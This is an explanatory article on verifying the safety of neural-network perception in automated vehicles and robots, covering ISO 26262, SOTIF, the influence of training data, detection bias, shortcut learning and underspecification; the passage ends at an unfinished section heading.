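# Safety verification of learned perception in automated vehicles and mobile robots: from writing programs to selecting training data

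## Perception, neural networks and conventional safety verification

Automated cars, delivery robots and driverless warehouse trucks use deep neural networks to find people, vehicles and obstacles. A training procedure derives how such a network recognises a person from examples that engineers collect, not from rules that they write. Safety verification of learned perception means establishing that such a machine recognises its surroundings well enough to be safe. This is difficult largely because the established methods for vehicle software were developed for programs that people write line by line against a specification.

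In this field, verification means checking that a product meets its stated requirements. Validation means checking that meeting those requirements makes the product fit and safe for its intended use. A braking function can pass verification but fail validation if its requirements are too weak.

### What perception delivers

Perception is the part of a vehicle or robot that turns sensor signals into statements about the surroundings. Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb in front of a car with a camera. Many times a second, the camera produces a grid of numbers giving the brightness and colour of a few million points, with nothing to mark out a person. Perception has to turn this grid into a statement such as "person, 20 metres ahead, moving left" for the braking software.

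Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, describe the whole arrangement as a loop of sensing, planning and acting, with automated emergency braking as their running example. The sensing stage keeps a context model up to date, which for emergency braking might hold the positions, bounding boxes and motion vectors of nearby cars and cyclists. The planning stage picks a manoeuvre on the basis of that model, and the execution stage carries it out. Trained networks often do the sensing, while planning usually rests on more traditional software. (Some developers train one network to go all the way from sensor data to steering, which is called end-to-end driving.)

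Even a defect-free planner will drive on if a pedestrian is missing from the context model. Engineers call this error a miss. The opposite error is a "ghost", an object in the model that does not exist on the road. Ghosts are also a safety problem because an unnecessary emergency stop can itself do severe harm. Interpreting a single image correctly is not enough. *AI-based Perception and Scene Understanding*, a course page on roboticlab.eu, lists tracking objects over time and predicting their paths among the tasks of perception, and states that detections which flicker from one image to the next can make planning unstable.

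### From written rules to trained networks

In older perception systems, programmers wrote algorithms to pick out edges, colours and motion, and further rules to classify the result. A rule for pedestrians might require a shape taller than it is wide, with something round on top and two roughly vertical edges below. According to roboticlab.eu, such systems coped with controlled conditions but failed when lighting, weather, sensor noise and unexpected objects varied as they do on real roads. The pedestrian rule, for example, misses a person in a long coat or one half hidden by a parked van, and it may well classify a parking meter as a pedestrian. Each correction to the rule creates new exceptions, which need further corrections.

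More careful programming would probably not have made hand-written perception programs work. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) point to evidence that rules can only partly specify human categories such as "pedestrian", and that examples have to supply the rest. They conclude that recognizing such categories may require machine learning. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024), a textbook, also counts image recognition among the tasks for which writing a program by hand is extremely hard, if it is possible at all.

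A deep neural network is a mathematical function with millions or more adjustable numbers, called weights. It receives an image as numbers, which successive layers multiply by weights and add together, with a simple non-linear step in between. The resulting numbers represent boxes, object classes and degrees of confidence. The weights start out more or less random, so the output is useless until training adjusts them.

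The training data are the examples from which the procedure computes the weights, usually sensor recordings with labels. A label is the answer attached to an example: a person has looked at the image and drawn a box around the pedestrian. The network processes the image, and the training program compares output and label and computes the loss, a number for how wrong the output is. A common loss for classification is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the network assigned to the correct answer. If the network gave "pedestrian" a probability of 0.30, the loss is 1.20; at 0.40 it would have been 0.92. The program then works out, for each weight, in which direction a small change would lower the loss, and takes a small step that way:

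new weight = old weight − η × (slope of the loss with respect to that weight)

Here η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The program repeats this step, normally on a small batch of images at a time, until the loss no longer falls by a useful amount. The developers then freeze the weights and install the same network in every vehicle of the series. The network usually learns nothing more on the road.

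Before release, developers measure how often the frozen network errs on a test set of examples they kept out of training. If the network overlooks 30 of 1,000 pedestrians in the test set, the estimated miss rate is 3 per cent. This estimate has only a statistical guarantee. Salay and colleagues add that a trained model seldom gets everything right even on test data, so designers must assume it will sometimes fail.

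The developers in this procedure chose the network's layout, the loss and, above all, the examples, but nobody wrote down what a pedestrian looks like. The best-known name for this way of working comes from "Software 2.0", a 2017 essay by Andrej Karpathy, then director of AI at Tesla. As *Wasted large language models* (2026) summarises the idea, Software 1.0 is code that people write, while in Software 2.0 the instructions to the computer are a network's weights. *Agility in Software 2.0* (2021) justifies the practice on the grounds that, for many tasks, it is easier to collect and annotate good data than to program the mapping from input to output. According to the abstract of a talk by Karpathy, included in Tenstorrent's *Andrej Karpathy on Building the Software 2.0 Stack*, developers' attention therefore moves from designing an algorithm to curating large, varied and clean datasets.

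He had encountered this in his own work. Eleven months after he joined Tesla, the news site Electrek reported that he now lost more sleep over datasets than over models and algorithms. One of his examples was labelling road lines, which vary considerably between regions.

The bolder forecast that weights would replace all written code has not come true. *The Biomimetic Architecture of Software 4.0* (2026) describes a hybrid, and the kind of vehicle that Rueß and Burton describe is also a hybrid, with learned sensing and conventional planning. Automated vehicles therefore still need a good deal of conventional verification.

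### How conventional verification works

ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), is the main reference for road vehicles. It covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, including software.

Work begins with a hazard analysis, in which engineers ask how a malfunction could hurt someone. They rate each hazardous event by the severity of the injury, how often vehicles are in the relevant situation, and how well a driver could still control it. The rating gives an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A (least stringent) to D (most stringent). Events below A need only ordinary quality management. For each hazard, the engineers write a safety goal, a top-level statement of what must not happen. The goal takes on the hazard's ASIL, as Salay and colleagues explain, and the requirements derived from the goal inherit it.

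From there, development follows the V-model, which pairs each level of requirements or design with a level of testing. Engineers work down the left branch, refining safety goals into technical requirements, an architecture and finally code. They then work up the right branch, testing individual software units, the assembled software, the system and finally the vehicle. The software vendor itemis stresses traceability, which requires developers to document the whole chain from safety goal to test case.

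A speed limiter makes a convenient illustration. The driver sets a maximum, say 100 km/h, and above it the limiter reduces the drive torque (the turning force on the wheels) that the accelerator pedal requests. One hazard is that a defective limiter increases the torque, so that the car surges forward unasked. Suppose the analysts arrive at ASIL B. Their safety goal might read: the limiter shall never cause more torque than the driver requests. The software requirement derived from it might be that, when the limiter is on and the measured speed exceeds the set speed, the software passes on the smaller of two values, the pedal torque and the torque that would hold the set speed; otherwise it passes on the pedal torque. A programmer turns this into three lines:

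```
torque = pedal_torque
if limiter_on and speed > set_speed:
    torque = min(pedal_torque, holding_torque)
```

In a code review, a colleague can see within a minute that the output never exceeds the pedal torque, whatever the speed. The unit therefore meets the safety goal for every possible input, provided the pedal signal is right. A static analysis tool also searches the code for typical mistakes without running it. According to Verifysoft's *ISO 26262 Road Vehicles*, a tool vendor's guide, the standard highly recommends static analysis from ASIL B upwards.

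The next step is unit testing, where structural code coverage helps determine how many tests are enough. It measures how much of a program's structure the tests have executed. A test with the limiter on at 105 km/h runs all three lines, which gives full statement coverage, but it takes only the branch of the if-statement where the condition is true. A second test at 80 km/h takes the false branch and completes the branch coverage. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), the strictest of the usual measures, also requires tests in which each single condition changes the outcome by itself, so the tester needs a third run at 105 km/h with the limiter off. Which measure applies depends on the ASIL.

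The team then tests the limiter together with the motor control, and afterwards in a car on a track. Every item has an identifier. An assessor can pick any test and follow the links back to the hazard of the surging car. If somebody later changes the requirement, the team can use the same links to find which lines of code and tests to recheck.

The limiter example uses only a few of the available methods. Salay and colleagues counted 75 software techniques in ISO 26262's part on software, 34 of them for individual units, and how strongly the standard recommends each one depends on the ASIL. Citing earlier work by Spanfelner and colleagues, they note that the left branch of the V assumes the specification fully describes a component's behaviour, so that engineers can check each refinement against the level above. This holds for the limiter but not for pedestrian recognition, where a training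 set, which is always incomplete, replaces the detailed specification. Reviewers can still read the program that multiplies the network's weights, but they cannot tell from it which pedestrians the network overlooks.

### When nothing is broken

If a programmer types "<" instead of ">" in the limiter's code, every car has the same systematic fault. A memory cell failing in one car is a random hardware failure. In both cases the limiter departs from its design, and ISO 26262 deals with preventing such departures or detecting them in time.

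Suppose a pedestrian in dark clothes is ahead of the car at dusk. The network gives "person" a confidence of 0.2, but the software reports only objects above 0.5, so the car drives on. A workshop would find nothing to repair, because the camera works, the processor calculated correctly, and the weights are the ones the developers released.

Cases like this fall under a separate standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). The title gives the field its abbreviation, SOTIF, which means the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards that arise because a function is inadequate as specified or as built. ISO (2022) distinguishes an insufficient specification, such as one that omits an uncommon road sign, from a performance insufficiency, which is a limit of technical capability such as a sensor's range. Either stays latent until a triggering condition activates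 it. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a motorway misidentifies a road sign as a vehicle ahead and brakes. The circumstance that leads to the error is the triggering condition, and the poor recognition accuracy is the insufficiency. In the pedestrian case, dusk and dark clothing are the triggering condition.

The triggering conditions a vehicle will meet depend on its operational design domain (ODD), the range of roads, speeds, weather, light and other conditions in which the system is designed to operate. If a network is weak at dusk, the manufacturer can retrain it, add a sensor, or restrict the ODD to daylight. Restricting the ODD does not improve the network, but it keeps the vehicle out of the conditions where the network is weak, provided the system cannot be used after sunset.

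Most recognition errors fall under SOTIF because they result from how networks are trained rather than from a malfunction. A malfunction requires a fault, such as a loose cable or a flipped bit that alters a weight, whereas every trained network has a residual error rate at release, which is present in every copy. This argument is based on how networks are made, not on accident data, but the standards draw the line in the same place. ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe, and its software part does not address "nominal performance" (ISO, 2018). ISO 21448 mentions machine learning in its introduction and explicitly covers the functional insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms.

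The line is less clean than this sounds. ISO concedes that one could read functional insufficiencies as systematic faults, and justifies the second standard by the different measures they call for. Salay and colleagues, writing five years before ISO 21448 appeared in its present form, did treat defects in a training set as faults, for which engineers should use special detection tools within ISO 26262. If annotators forgot to label the cyclists in one batch of images, an engineer could file the resulting misses under either heading. A manufacturer needs both standards in any case, since ISO 21448 excludes the faults that ISO 26262 covers. (A 2024 specification, ISO/PAS 8800, adds guidance on artificial intelligence in particular.)

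For the limiter, a reviewer could establish that a particular error does not occur. Under ISO 21448, the manufacturer instead sets an acceptance criterion, such as a tolerable rate of one accident per X kilometres derived from traffic statistics. It then sets a validation target, used to argue that the vehicle meets this criterion, such as an endurance run of Y hours without hazardous behaviour. The standard gives no values for X and Y in these examples.

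## How training data determine what a network recognises

A trained network misses some kinds of pedestrians more often than others. Whether it detects a pedestrian in dark clothes at dusk depends heavily on how many such pedestrians are in the training data and how much each one counts when the network's weights are calculated.

### The average over all examples

The loss described above is a number for a single example. Training lowers the average of this number over all N examples:

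L(w) = (1/N) × [ℓ₁(w) + ℓ₂(w) + … + ℓ_N(w)]

Here w is the vector of the network's weights and ℓᵢ(w) is the loss on example i. Each example's loss is multiplied by the same factor 1/N, whether the example shows an empty motorway or a child between parked cars.

Suppose 99 per cent of the examples come from situation A, say pedestrians by day, and 1 per cent from situation B, pedestrians at night. Grouping the sum by situation gives

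L = 0.99 × L_A + 0.01 × L_B

where L_A and L_B are the average losses within each situation. Error rates average in the same way and are easier to picture. If the error rate in B rises from 5 to 50 per cent, the overall rate rises by 0.01 × 45 = 0.45 percentage points. A rise of about 0.45 points in A costs the average just as much (0.45 ÷ 0.99, to be exact). A change of weights that gains half a point in A is therefore worth making on this measure, even if the network then misses every second pedestrian at night.

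| | Error in A | Error in B | Plain average | Average with B counted tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 3.0% | 5% | 3.02% | 3.18% |
| Network 2 | 2.5% | 50% | 2.98% | 6.86% |

Network 2 has the better plain average, and a test set with the same mixture of day and night would also rank it first.

Despite this arithmetic, training does not have to sacrifice B, because a network with millions of weights can often fit both situations in the training data. The network still tends to perform worse on new images of B, because a dataset of 100,000 images contains only 1,000 from which to learn what people look like at night.

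Engineers can change the priorities by re-weighting, which multiplies the loss of every B example by a factor. With a factor of ten, B's share of the average rises from 1 to about 9 per cent. The same 45-point deterioration in B then counts as much as 4.5 points in A, so Network 1 scores clearly better on the weighted average.

Adding 9,000 new night images to the 100,000 produces the same shares as the factor of ten. It also brings in thousands of further coats, postures and street corners, whereas re-weighting only increases the influence of the 1,000 images already there, wrong labels included. Simply driving ten times as far and keeping everything leaves the shares as they were. B then has 10,000 examples, which helps, but still only 1 per cent of the average. (How developers find rare examples without driving that far is a matter for the section on collecting data.)

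The size of the factor is a safety decision that cannot be derived from the data. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) compares the training average with the usual safety definition of risk, exposure multiplied by severity. The training average reflects exposure because frequent situations contribute many examples, but it reflects severity only if engineers weight the loss or over-sample dangerous cases.

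### German cars and American cars

Experiments that change the training data and keep the network's design fixed give the most direct evidence that data shape behaviour. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, trained the same car detector separately on five public driving datasets and tested each trained network on all five. The detector used lidar data (distances measured with laser pulses) to draw a three-dimensional box around each car. A box counted as correct if the volume it shared with the labelled box was at least 70 per cent of the two boxes' combined volume.

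The KITTI dataset contains daytime, clear-weather data from around Karlsruhe, Germany, while Waymo's dataset contains data from Phoenix, Mountain View and San Francisco. On unobstructed cars within 30 metres in the Waymo dataset, the network trained on Waymo data reached an average precision of 85.3 out of 100, and the network trained on KITTI reached 11.9. Average precision combines how many of the cars a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct.

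The network could still detect American cars. Wang and colleagues also tested in the other direction, on KITTI. When they relaxed the required overlap between predicted and true boxes to 40 per cent or less, the networks trained elsewhere did about as well as the one trained on KITTI. They found the cars but drew boxes of the wrong size, close to the sizes common in their own training data. Germany's best-selling car at the time was the Volkswagen Golf, about four metres long, and America's was the Ford F-series truck, about five. A lidar measures only the sides of a car that face it, so the network has to estimate the rest from the cars in its training examples.

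To check this explanation, the researchers gave each car that the KITTI network had detected on Waymo its true size, without changing its position or orientation. The score rose from 11.9 to 77.1. They then tried a remedy that needed no labelled American scenes. They calculated the difference in average car size between the two datasets, enlarged the labelled boxes in the German scenes by that amount, stretched the laser points inside to match, and trained the network further on the altered scenes. This brought the score to 53.3. Further training on ten labelled scenes from the target dataset brought it to 70.9. Adding the same size difference to the finished network's output brought it to only 16.2, and lowered the score on data from Miami and Pittsburgh.

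The raw comparison between datasets is confounded because the vehicles also carried different lidars. The test with enlarged German cars is better evidence because the researchers changed little except the cars' size. Differences in sensors, streets and car shapes presumably all contribute to the remaining gap between 53.3 and 85.3.

A network can also overfit to the particular streets in its training data. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil et al., 2025) describes a study of networks that draw a road map from sensor data. In two widely used datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, the training and test portions often cover the same places. When the researchers divided the data so that these places no longer overlapped, performance dropped significantly, because some of the earlier performance had depended on training on the test locations.

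### Which pedestrians the data contain

For detecting pedestrians, the variety of the training data seems to matter more than any single measurement such as length. *Generalizable Pedestrian Detection* (Hasan, Liao and colleagues, 2020) compared detectors across several datasets. The Caltech dataset comes from ten hours of driving in Los Angeles and contains 1,273 different people. CityPersons covers 27 cities in Germany and neighbouring countries, with about 19,000 people. The paper reports the miss rate averaged over settings from one false alarm per hundred images to one per image. Unless stated otherwise, this rate is for people at least 50 pixels tall and mostly visible.

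The CityPersons dataset covers many cities, while Caltech covers Los Angeles. Cascade R-CNN, a general-purpose object detector, missed 11.2 per cent of the CityPersons pedestrians when trained on CityPersons and 36.5 per cent when trained on Caltech. On the Caltech test, training on CityPersons instead of Caltech raised the miss rate only from 6.2 to 8.8 per cent.

Hasan and colleagues also trained on Wider Pedestrian, a collection of 90,000 surveillance and street images. This cut the miss rate on Caltech from 6.2 to 3.2 per cent, although the training data included no Caltech images. For heavily hidden people the miss rate fell from 55.3 to 31.7 per cent, but for small figures, between 50 and 75 pixels tall, it rose from 7.4 to 10.8 per cent. People appear small when they are far away, and a fast car has to start braking for them at that distance. A developer who checked only the overall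 miss rate would not have noticed that the detector had become worse at finding small figures.

On CityPersons, training on the same broad collection gave worse results than training on CityPersons' own images (16.0 against 11.2 per cent). The best result, 9.7 per cent, came from training first on the broad collection and then on EuroCity Persons, a set of street images from 31 European cities. This training used no CityPersons images. Training on EuroCity Persons alone, which has ten times as many people as CityPersons, gave 10.9 per cent. More data helped, but their content and the order of training also mattered.

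### Children, adults and darkness

In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether pedestrian detectors miss some groups of people more than others. They ran eight published, pre-trained detectors on 8,311 street images from four test sets. Annotators had labelled the apparent age and gender of the people in the images, and one test set also had labels for skin tone. As in Hasan and colleagues' work, the people were at least 50 pixels tall, with little or nothing blocking them from view.

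| Average miss rate of eight detectors | Day | Night | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 18.8% | 37.7% | 23.8% |
| Children | 41.3% | 63.2% | 43.9% |
| Men | 17.2% | 33.2% | 20.3% |
| Women | 17.3% | 36.6% | 21.5% |
| Lighter skin | 27.3% | 47.2% | 30.2% |
| Darker skin | 27.2% | 44.0% | 29.7% |

All eight detectors missed children significantly more often than adults. They missed men and women almost equally often by day, but at night six of them missed women significantly more often. Skin tone made no significant difference on average, though three of the general-purpose detectors missed people with lighter skin two to four points more often.

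Children made up only 591 of the 20,115 people with an age label, so the average miss rate for the whole group, about 24.3 per cent, is barely half a percentage point above the rate for adults. A developer who saw only this average would not suspect that the detectors miss more than two in five children.

Li and colleagues did not vary the training data, so their study cannot show whether the detectors missed children because the training sets contained too few of them. They suggest another cause, which is that children occupy fewer pixels and small objects are hard to detect. Comparing children with adults of the same height in the image would help separate the two explanations, and so would retraining a detector on many more images of children. If size in the image is the cause, a higher-resolution camera may help more than additional training images of children.

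The differences between detectors are at least as large as those between groups. At night, Faster R-CNN missed 7 per cent of adults, while CSP, a specialised pedestrian detector, missed 63 per cent. The two differ in both design and training, so the comparison cannot show which caused the gap.

### Cues that merely accompany the object

A network trained on many images of pedestrians can still learn to recognise them by the wrong features. Training reinforces any pattern that lowers the loss, often including the background of an image. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test data resembling the training data but fails under other conditions. It gives the example of a network that recognises cows on pasture but not on a beach. Conversely, a network may label an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing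 sheep.

They also trained a small network to distinguish stars from moons, a toy case in which the cause is easy to see. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement. When the researchers placed the shapes elsewhere, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned the positions and ignored the shapes. Classifying by shape and classifying by position fit the training data equally well, so a test set drawn from the same source could not show which rule the network had learned.

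If nearly every pedestrian in the training data stands on a pavement or a crossing, a network can learn to use kerbs and crossing stripes as evidence of a person. It may then miss someone who has climbed out of a broken-down car on a motorway, with neither nearby.

*ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) measured this dependence in five detectors, including recent designs such as YOLO26 and RF-DETR. It used everyday photographs, not driving scenes, and placed each object unchanged in front of a different natural background. Missed objects per image rose by 90 per cent for the least affected detector and by 227 per cent for the most affected, Faster R-CNN. Average precision, the usual summary score, changed much less, partly because false alarms became rarer. Faster R-CNN kept about 89 per cent of its average precision.

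The pedestrian at dusk in the previous section received a confidence of 0.2, so a lower reporting threshold would have caught him. In this experiment, however, most misses occurred because the detectors formed fewer usable candidate boxes, so a lower threshold would recover little. Because pasted objects can look artificial, the researchers also sorted unaltered photographs by how typical the scene was for the object, and found a similar dependence on context.

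Every detector variant that Zlotnikov and colleagues trained with altered object–background combinations did better than the one trained only on the original photographs, on both altered and unaltered test images. However, this training recovered only part of the lost performance.

Rare situations are especially prone to this problem. *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) reports that in image classification, having few examples can itself lead a network to rely on shortcuts. This is plausible for the night pedestrians as well. If the 1,000 images come from a few evenings on the same few streets, a particular row of street lamps may predict "person" as well as the person does. Geirhos and colleagues argue that even large datasets usually contain many shortcut opportunities, for example because cows do stand on grass most of the time.

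Developers can look for a shortcut by testing the network on cases where the cue and the object do not appear together, such as people without a pavement and pavements without people. *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery*, a 2026 paper, describes methods that evaluate a network on the group of such cases where it performs worst, instead of on its average performance. They then improve performance on that group by re-weighting it or by retraining only the network's last layer. But someone must already suspect the cue to form these groups.

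End-to-end driving networks learn from recordings of human drivers, which allow a different kind of shortcut. According to *CausalVAD* (2026), the car's own recent speed and acceleration predict the driver's next action very well. A driver doing 50 km/h usually keeps doing 50 km/h. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) reports that networks given only the car's own state and its route can reach competitive scores. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) reports that common error measures change little when researchers remove all perception input. Good scores on these measures are therefore weak evidence that a network responds to a pedestrian ahead.

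### What the labels define

Somebody has to decide what each label means. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, which are missing from many detection datasets because nobody foresaw them. A network trained on these datasets would generally classify a scooter rider as a pedestrian.

Suppose the labelling instructions tell annotators to mark scooter riders as pedestrians. A network that assigns a rider a probability of 0.8 for "rider" and 0.2 for "pedestrian" then has a loss of −ln(0.2) = 1.61, and training pushes it towards "pedestrian". Any test against the same labels would count the trained network's answer as correct. However, the planner may then predict walking pace for somebody travelling at 20 km/h, and brake too late.

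A network also learns to ignore people whom the labelling instructions leave out. If annotators do not mark passengers inside a bus shelter, a box the network draws around one of them counts as a false alarm, and training suppresses it. Someone must also decide how to label a person pushing a bicycle, a child in a pram and a worker half inside a manhole, and those decisions may be recorded in a labelling manual that no safety engineer has read. Evaluation involves similar decisions. Li and colleagues counted a box as a detection if it had 50 per cent overlap, while Wang and colleagues required 70 per cent. The KITTI network that did very poorly at 70 per cent might have seemed adequate under a less strict rule.

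### What the data leave open

This evidence supports the claim that data govern behaviour, but data alone do not determine it, because the network's design also matters. In the toy case of stars and moons, Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which looks for the same patterns everywhere in the image, could not have taken the position shortcut. In end-to-end driving, *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) attributes the reliance on the car's own speed to designs that mix this signal into the image processing too early, and proposes keeping the two apart. However, *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) cites earlier evidence that data can matter as much as architecture when networks judge objects by surface texture and neglect shape.

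The pedestrian detection experiments of Hasan and colleagues allow a rough comparison between the effects of training data and detector design. Changing the training data of Cascade R-CNN changed its miss rate on CityPersons by 25 percentage points. Seven detectors of different design, all trained on Caltech, had miss rates on CityPersons between 36.5 and 52.4 per cent, a range of 16 points. The data had the larger effect here, but it was less than twice the effect of design.

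Design and data also interact. Two detectors, both trained on CityPersons, differed only in adjustments that specialists had made for pedestrian benchmarks. The adjustments reduced the miss rate on CityPersons from 24.1 to 15.4 per cent but raised it on Caltech from 17.6 to 21.1 per cent. The dataset had influenced the result both through training and through the engineers who tuned the design to it.

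Pre-training, which means training a network on a large general collection before the actual task, can considerably reduce a detector's errors. Hasan and colleagues tested this with MobileNet, a compact network for computers with little processing power. After training on EuroCity Persons alone, the detector missed 19.1 per cent of the CityPersons pedestrians. When it was trained on Wider Pedestrian first, it missed 11.4 per cent. If a manufacturer buys or downloads pre-trained weights, the network's behaviour may therefore depend on images the manufacturer did not collect.

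Networks trained with the same data, design and loss can still differ because of the random seed, a number that determines the weights' starting values. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in this seed. On the standard test, the copies averaged 75.9 per cent correct, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the standard test did not reliably predict its score on the pixelated images.

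D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many networks that do equally well on ordinary test data. Which one it returns depends on chance. Underspecification differs from a shortcut that every network would learn from the same data, because some of the equally good networks may behave as intended. In the study by D'Amour and colleagues, networks trained the same way disagreed more than their equal scores suggest. Two of them gave different answers on 16 per cent of the standard images and on 51 per cent of a collection of photographs showing objects in unusual settings and positions.

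More data and larger networks improved the scores but did not remove the variation between copies. The researchers repeated the test with 30 copies of a bigger classifier, pre-trained on about 300 million images. Accuracy on pixelated images rose from 19.7 to 55.5 per cent. On images with strongly altered contrast, it rose from 9.1 to 46.2 per cent, but the standard deviation also grew, from 0.8 to 1.9 percentage points. All 30 copies shared the same pre-training, so training each copy from scratch might have produced even more variation.

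These networks classified general photographs, and the size of the effect may differ in a driving network. A medical example in the same study more closely resembles a change of vehicle hardware. Ten networks for detecting eye disease, again differing only in their random starting values, were tested on images from a type of camera absent from their training data. Their results varied more on these images than on the standard test. A test result therefore applies only to the particular set of weights tested. If a developer retrains the network with another random seed, the new network may match the old one on the ordinary test set but still differ from it at dusk.

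## Which conventional verification steps no longer apply

The speed limiter from the first section has a complete requirement, readable code and unbroken links from hazard to test. Many ISO 26262 methods depend on properties like these. A pedestrian-detection network lacks several of them, so the steps that no longer apply are mostly those that require someone to read the component or compare it with a complete specification.

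### A complete specification

The limiter's requirement covers every input, whereas a set of 100,000 labelled images gives the right answer only for those images. The network also produces an output for a new image, but there is no specified answer to check it against.

Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, argue that the requirements of a trained function are implicit in its training data. This makes omissions hard to find. A reviewer is much more likely to notice that people in wheelchairs are missing from a written list of road users than from a folder of a million images.

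Training does not count as a verification step. Salay and colleagues point out that it fits the weights to the examples, so agreement with those examples is largely built in.

It may be impossible to write the missing specification. Spanfelner and colleagues argued in 2012, as reported by Salay and colleagues, that functions which perceive the surroundings may be inherently unspecifiable. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) illustrates the difficulty of specifying "pedestrian". A sufficient condition might be a standing object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected. Almost anything that meets this condition is a pedestrian, but it excludes a person in a wheelchair or one whose head is behind a sign. A necessary condition might be a height below 8 feet (2.4 metres). Nearly every pedestrian meets it, but so does a parking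 meter. The sufficient condition also relies on words such as "leg" and "head", which are as hard to define in terms of pixels as "pedestrian" is.

Engineers can still write down part of what they know. Salay and Czarnecki define a partial specification as a constraint on all inputs, including those outside the dataset:

for every input I: if I meets the precondition, then I and the output F(I) together meet the postcondition

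A complete specification allows exactly one output for each permitted input, while a partial one, such as the height limit, may allow several. Another kind of constraint is an invariant, which requires a function F to give the same output after a change g to the input I: F(g(I)) = F(I). If g adds snow to an image, F must still classify as a pedestrian anything it classified as one before. A tester can check this without knowing in advance what the image shows.

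A detection that violates a constraint such as the height limit is probably false, so the software can discard it. Such a constraint can't reveal a missed object, because there is no detection to measure. Catching misses requires a sufficient condition, and sufficient conditions depend on terms such as "leg" and "head" that are undefined.

It can be better to change the requirement so that a conventional program can meet it. Salay and Czarnecki compare "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" with "detect obstacles within 10 metres". They consider the obstacle requirement precise enough for conventional programming with lidar or radar, and a component that meets it also detects every pedestrian within that distance. They therefore propose using machine learning only where a conventional program cannot meet the requirement. Detecting obstacles may be enough to avoid a collision, but it is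 not enough to choose which of two obstacles to hit when the car cannot avoid both. "Obstacle" is also less precise than it looks, because someone has to decide whether plastic bags and clouds of steam count.

Engineers can also specify the data, for instance by stating which road users and conditions a dataset must contain. The next section covers these requirements.

### Traceability from hazard to implementation

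For a pedestrian-detection network, engineers can still trace requirements as far as the data. Salay and colleagues note that engineers can state a high-level requirement such as "identify pedestrians" completely and trace it to the hazard of hitting a pedestrian. They can then derive data requirements from it and check the collected data against them. They cannot trace the requirement from the data to the weights, because no particular group of weights implements a particular requirement.

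Suppose the manufacturer decides that the network must also recognise riders of electric scooters. The developers add images and retrain the network instead of following links from the requirement to a few lines of code. Retraining may alter every weight, so they also have to repeat the old pedestrian tests.

A passed test is also weaker evidence for the network than for the limiter, because the network may have detected the pedestrian because of the crossing stripes beneath her. Salay and Czarnecki therefore want developers to establish why each test passed or failed. That is sensible, but it requires some insight into how the network produces its outputs.

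### Review of readable code

In a walk-through, a programmer leads colleagues through the code step by step. An inspection is a more formal version. Neither works on a list of several million weights. Salay and Czarnecki particularly regret this for pedestrian recognition, because every reviewer knows what a pedestrian looks like and could spot bad logic in a readable model even without a specification.

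Explanation methods offer a partial substitute. Some produce a heat map of the image areas that contributed most to a detection. Others generate a sentence giving the reasons a person might have for the same answer. Salay and Czarnecki accept only explanations of the network's actual internal process as safety evidence, because a plausible sentence may be unrelated to how the network produced its output.

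They also propose that developers choose the most readable type of model that can do the job. One candidate is a deformable part model, which looks for body parts in a plausible arrangement. Developers who choose a less readable model than necessary would have to justify this in the safety case, the documented argument that the system is acceptably safe. They could still use deep networks where simpler models make too many errors.

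### Small units with stable interfaces

ISO 26262 requires developers to limit the size of software components and to give each a coherent task. An assessor can then examine one component at a time and combine the results.

A pedestrian detector within an otherwise conventional system partly fits this scheme because it has a defined interface, with images as input and a list of boxes as output. An assessor cannot divide it further, however. The layers in engineers' diagrams are only a general framework, and training supplies the function. Researchers may identify a part of the network that responds to legs, but Salay and colleagues warn that retraining on slightly different data can change this internal structure arbitrarily. This instability also makes it difficult to reuse an earlier safety assessment.

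End-to-end driving also removes the conventional interfaces, so an assessor may have no separate lane detection or path planning to examine. Salay and colleagues recommended in 2017 that ISO 26262 not encourage this approach. They also cited a theoretical result that, in some cases, end-to-end training needs exponentially more data than training a system with a programmed architecture.

### Analysis of faults

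Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a common way of linking faults to hazards. Engineers list how each part can fail and work out how each failure would affect the vehicle.

Salay and colleagues distinguish conventional faults from faults specific to machine learning. A random change to a network connection during operation is a conventional fault, caused by the software or hardware that runs the network. Faults specific to machine learning include a badly chosen network layout, a defective learning algorithm and a faulty training set, which have no direct equivalent in ordinary programs. The resulting failure is always an incorrect output for some input. Most software failures take this form, so Salay and colleagues conclude that the existing failure analysis still applies.

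"Incorrect output" is too coarse a category for a braking system. Engineers need to analyse missed objects, false detections and boxes half a metre out of place separately because their consequences differ. Tracing a failure back to its cause is harder. An engineer who finds "<" instead of ">" in the limiter's code can correct it, but a missed pedestrian may result from bad labels, too few similar training images or an unlucky random seed, and often there is no identifiable defect. *Introducing The ML FMEA*, from the driverless truck developer Torc, attempts to adapt failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to machine learning.

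### How many methods remain

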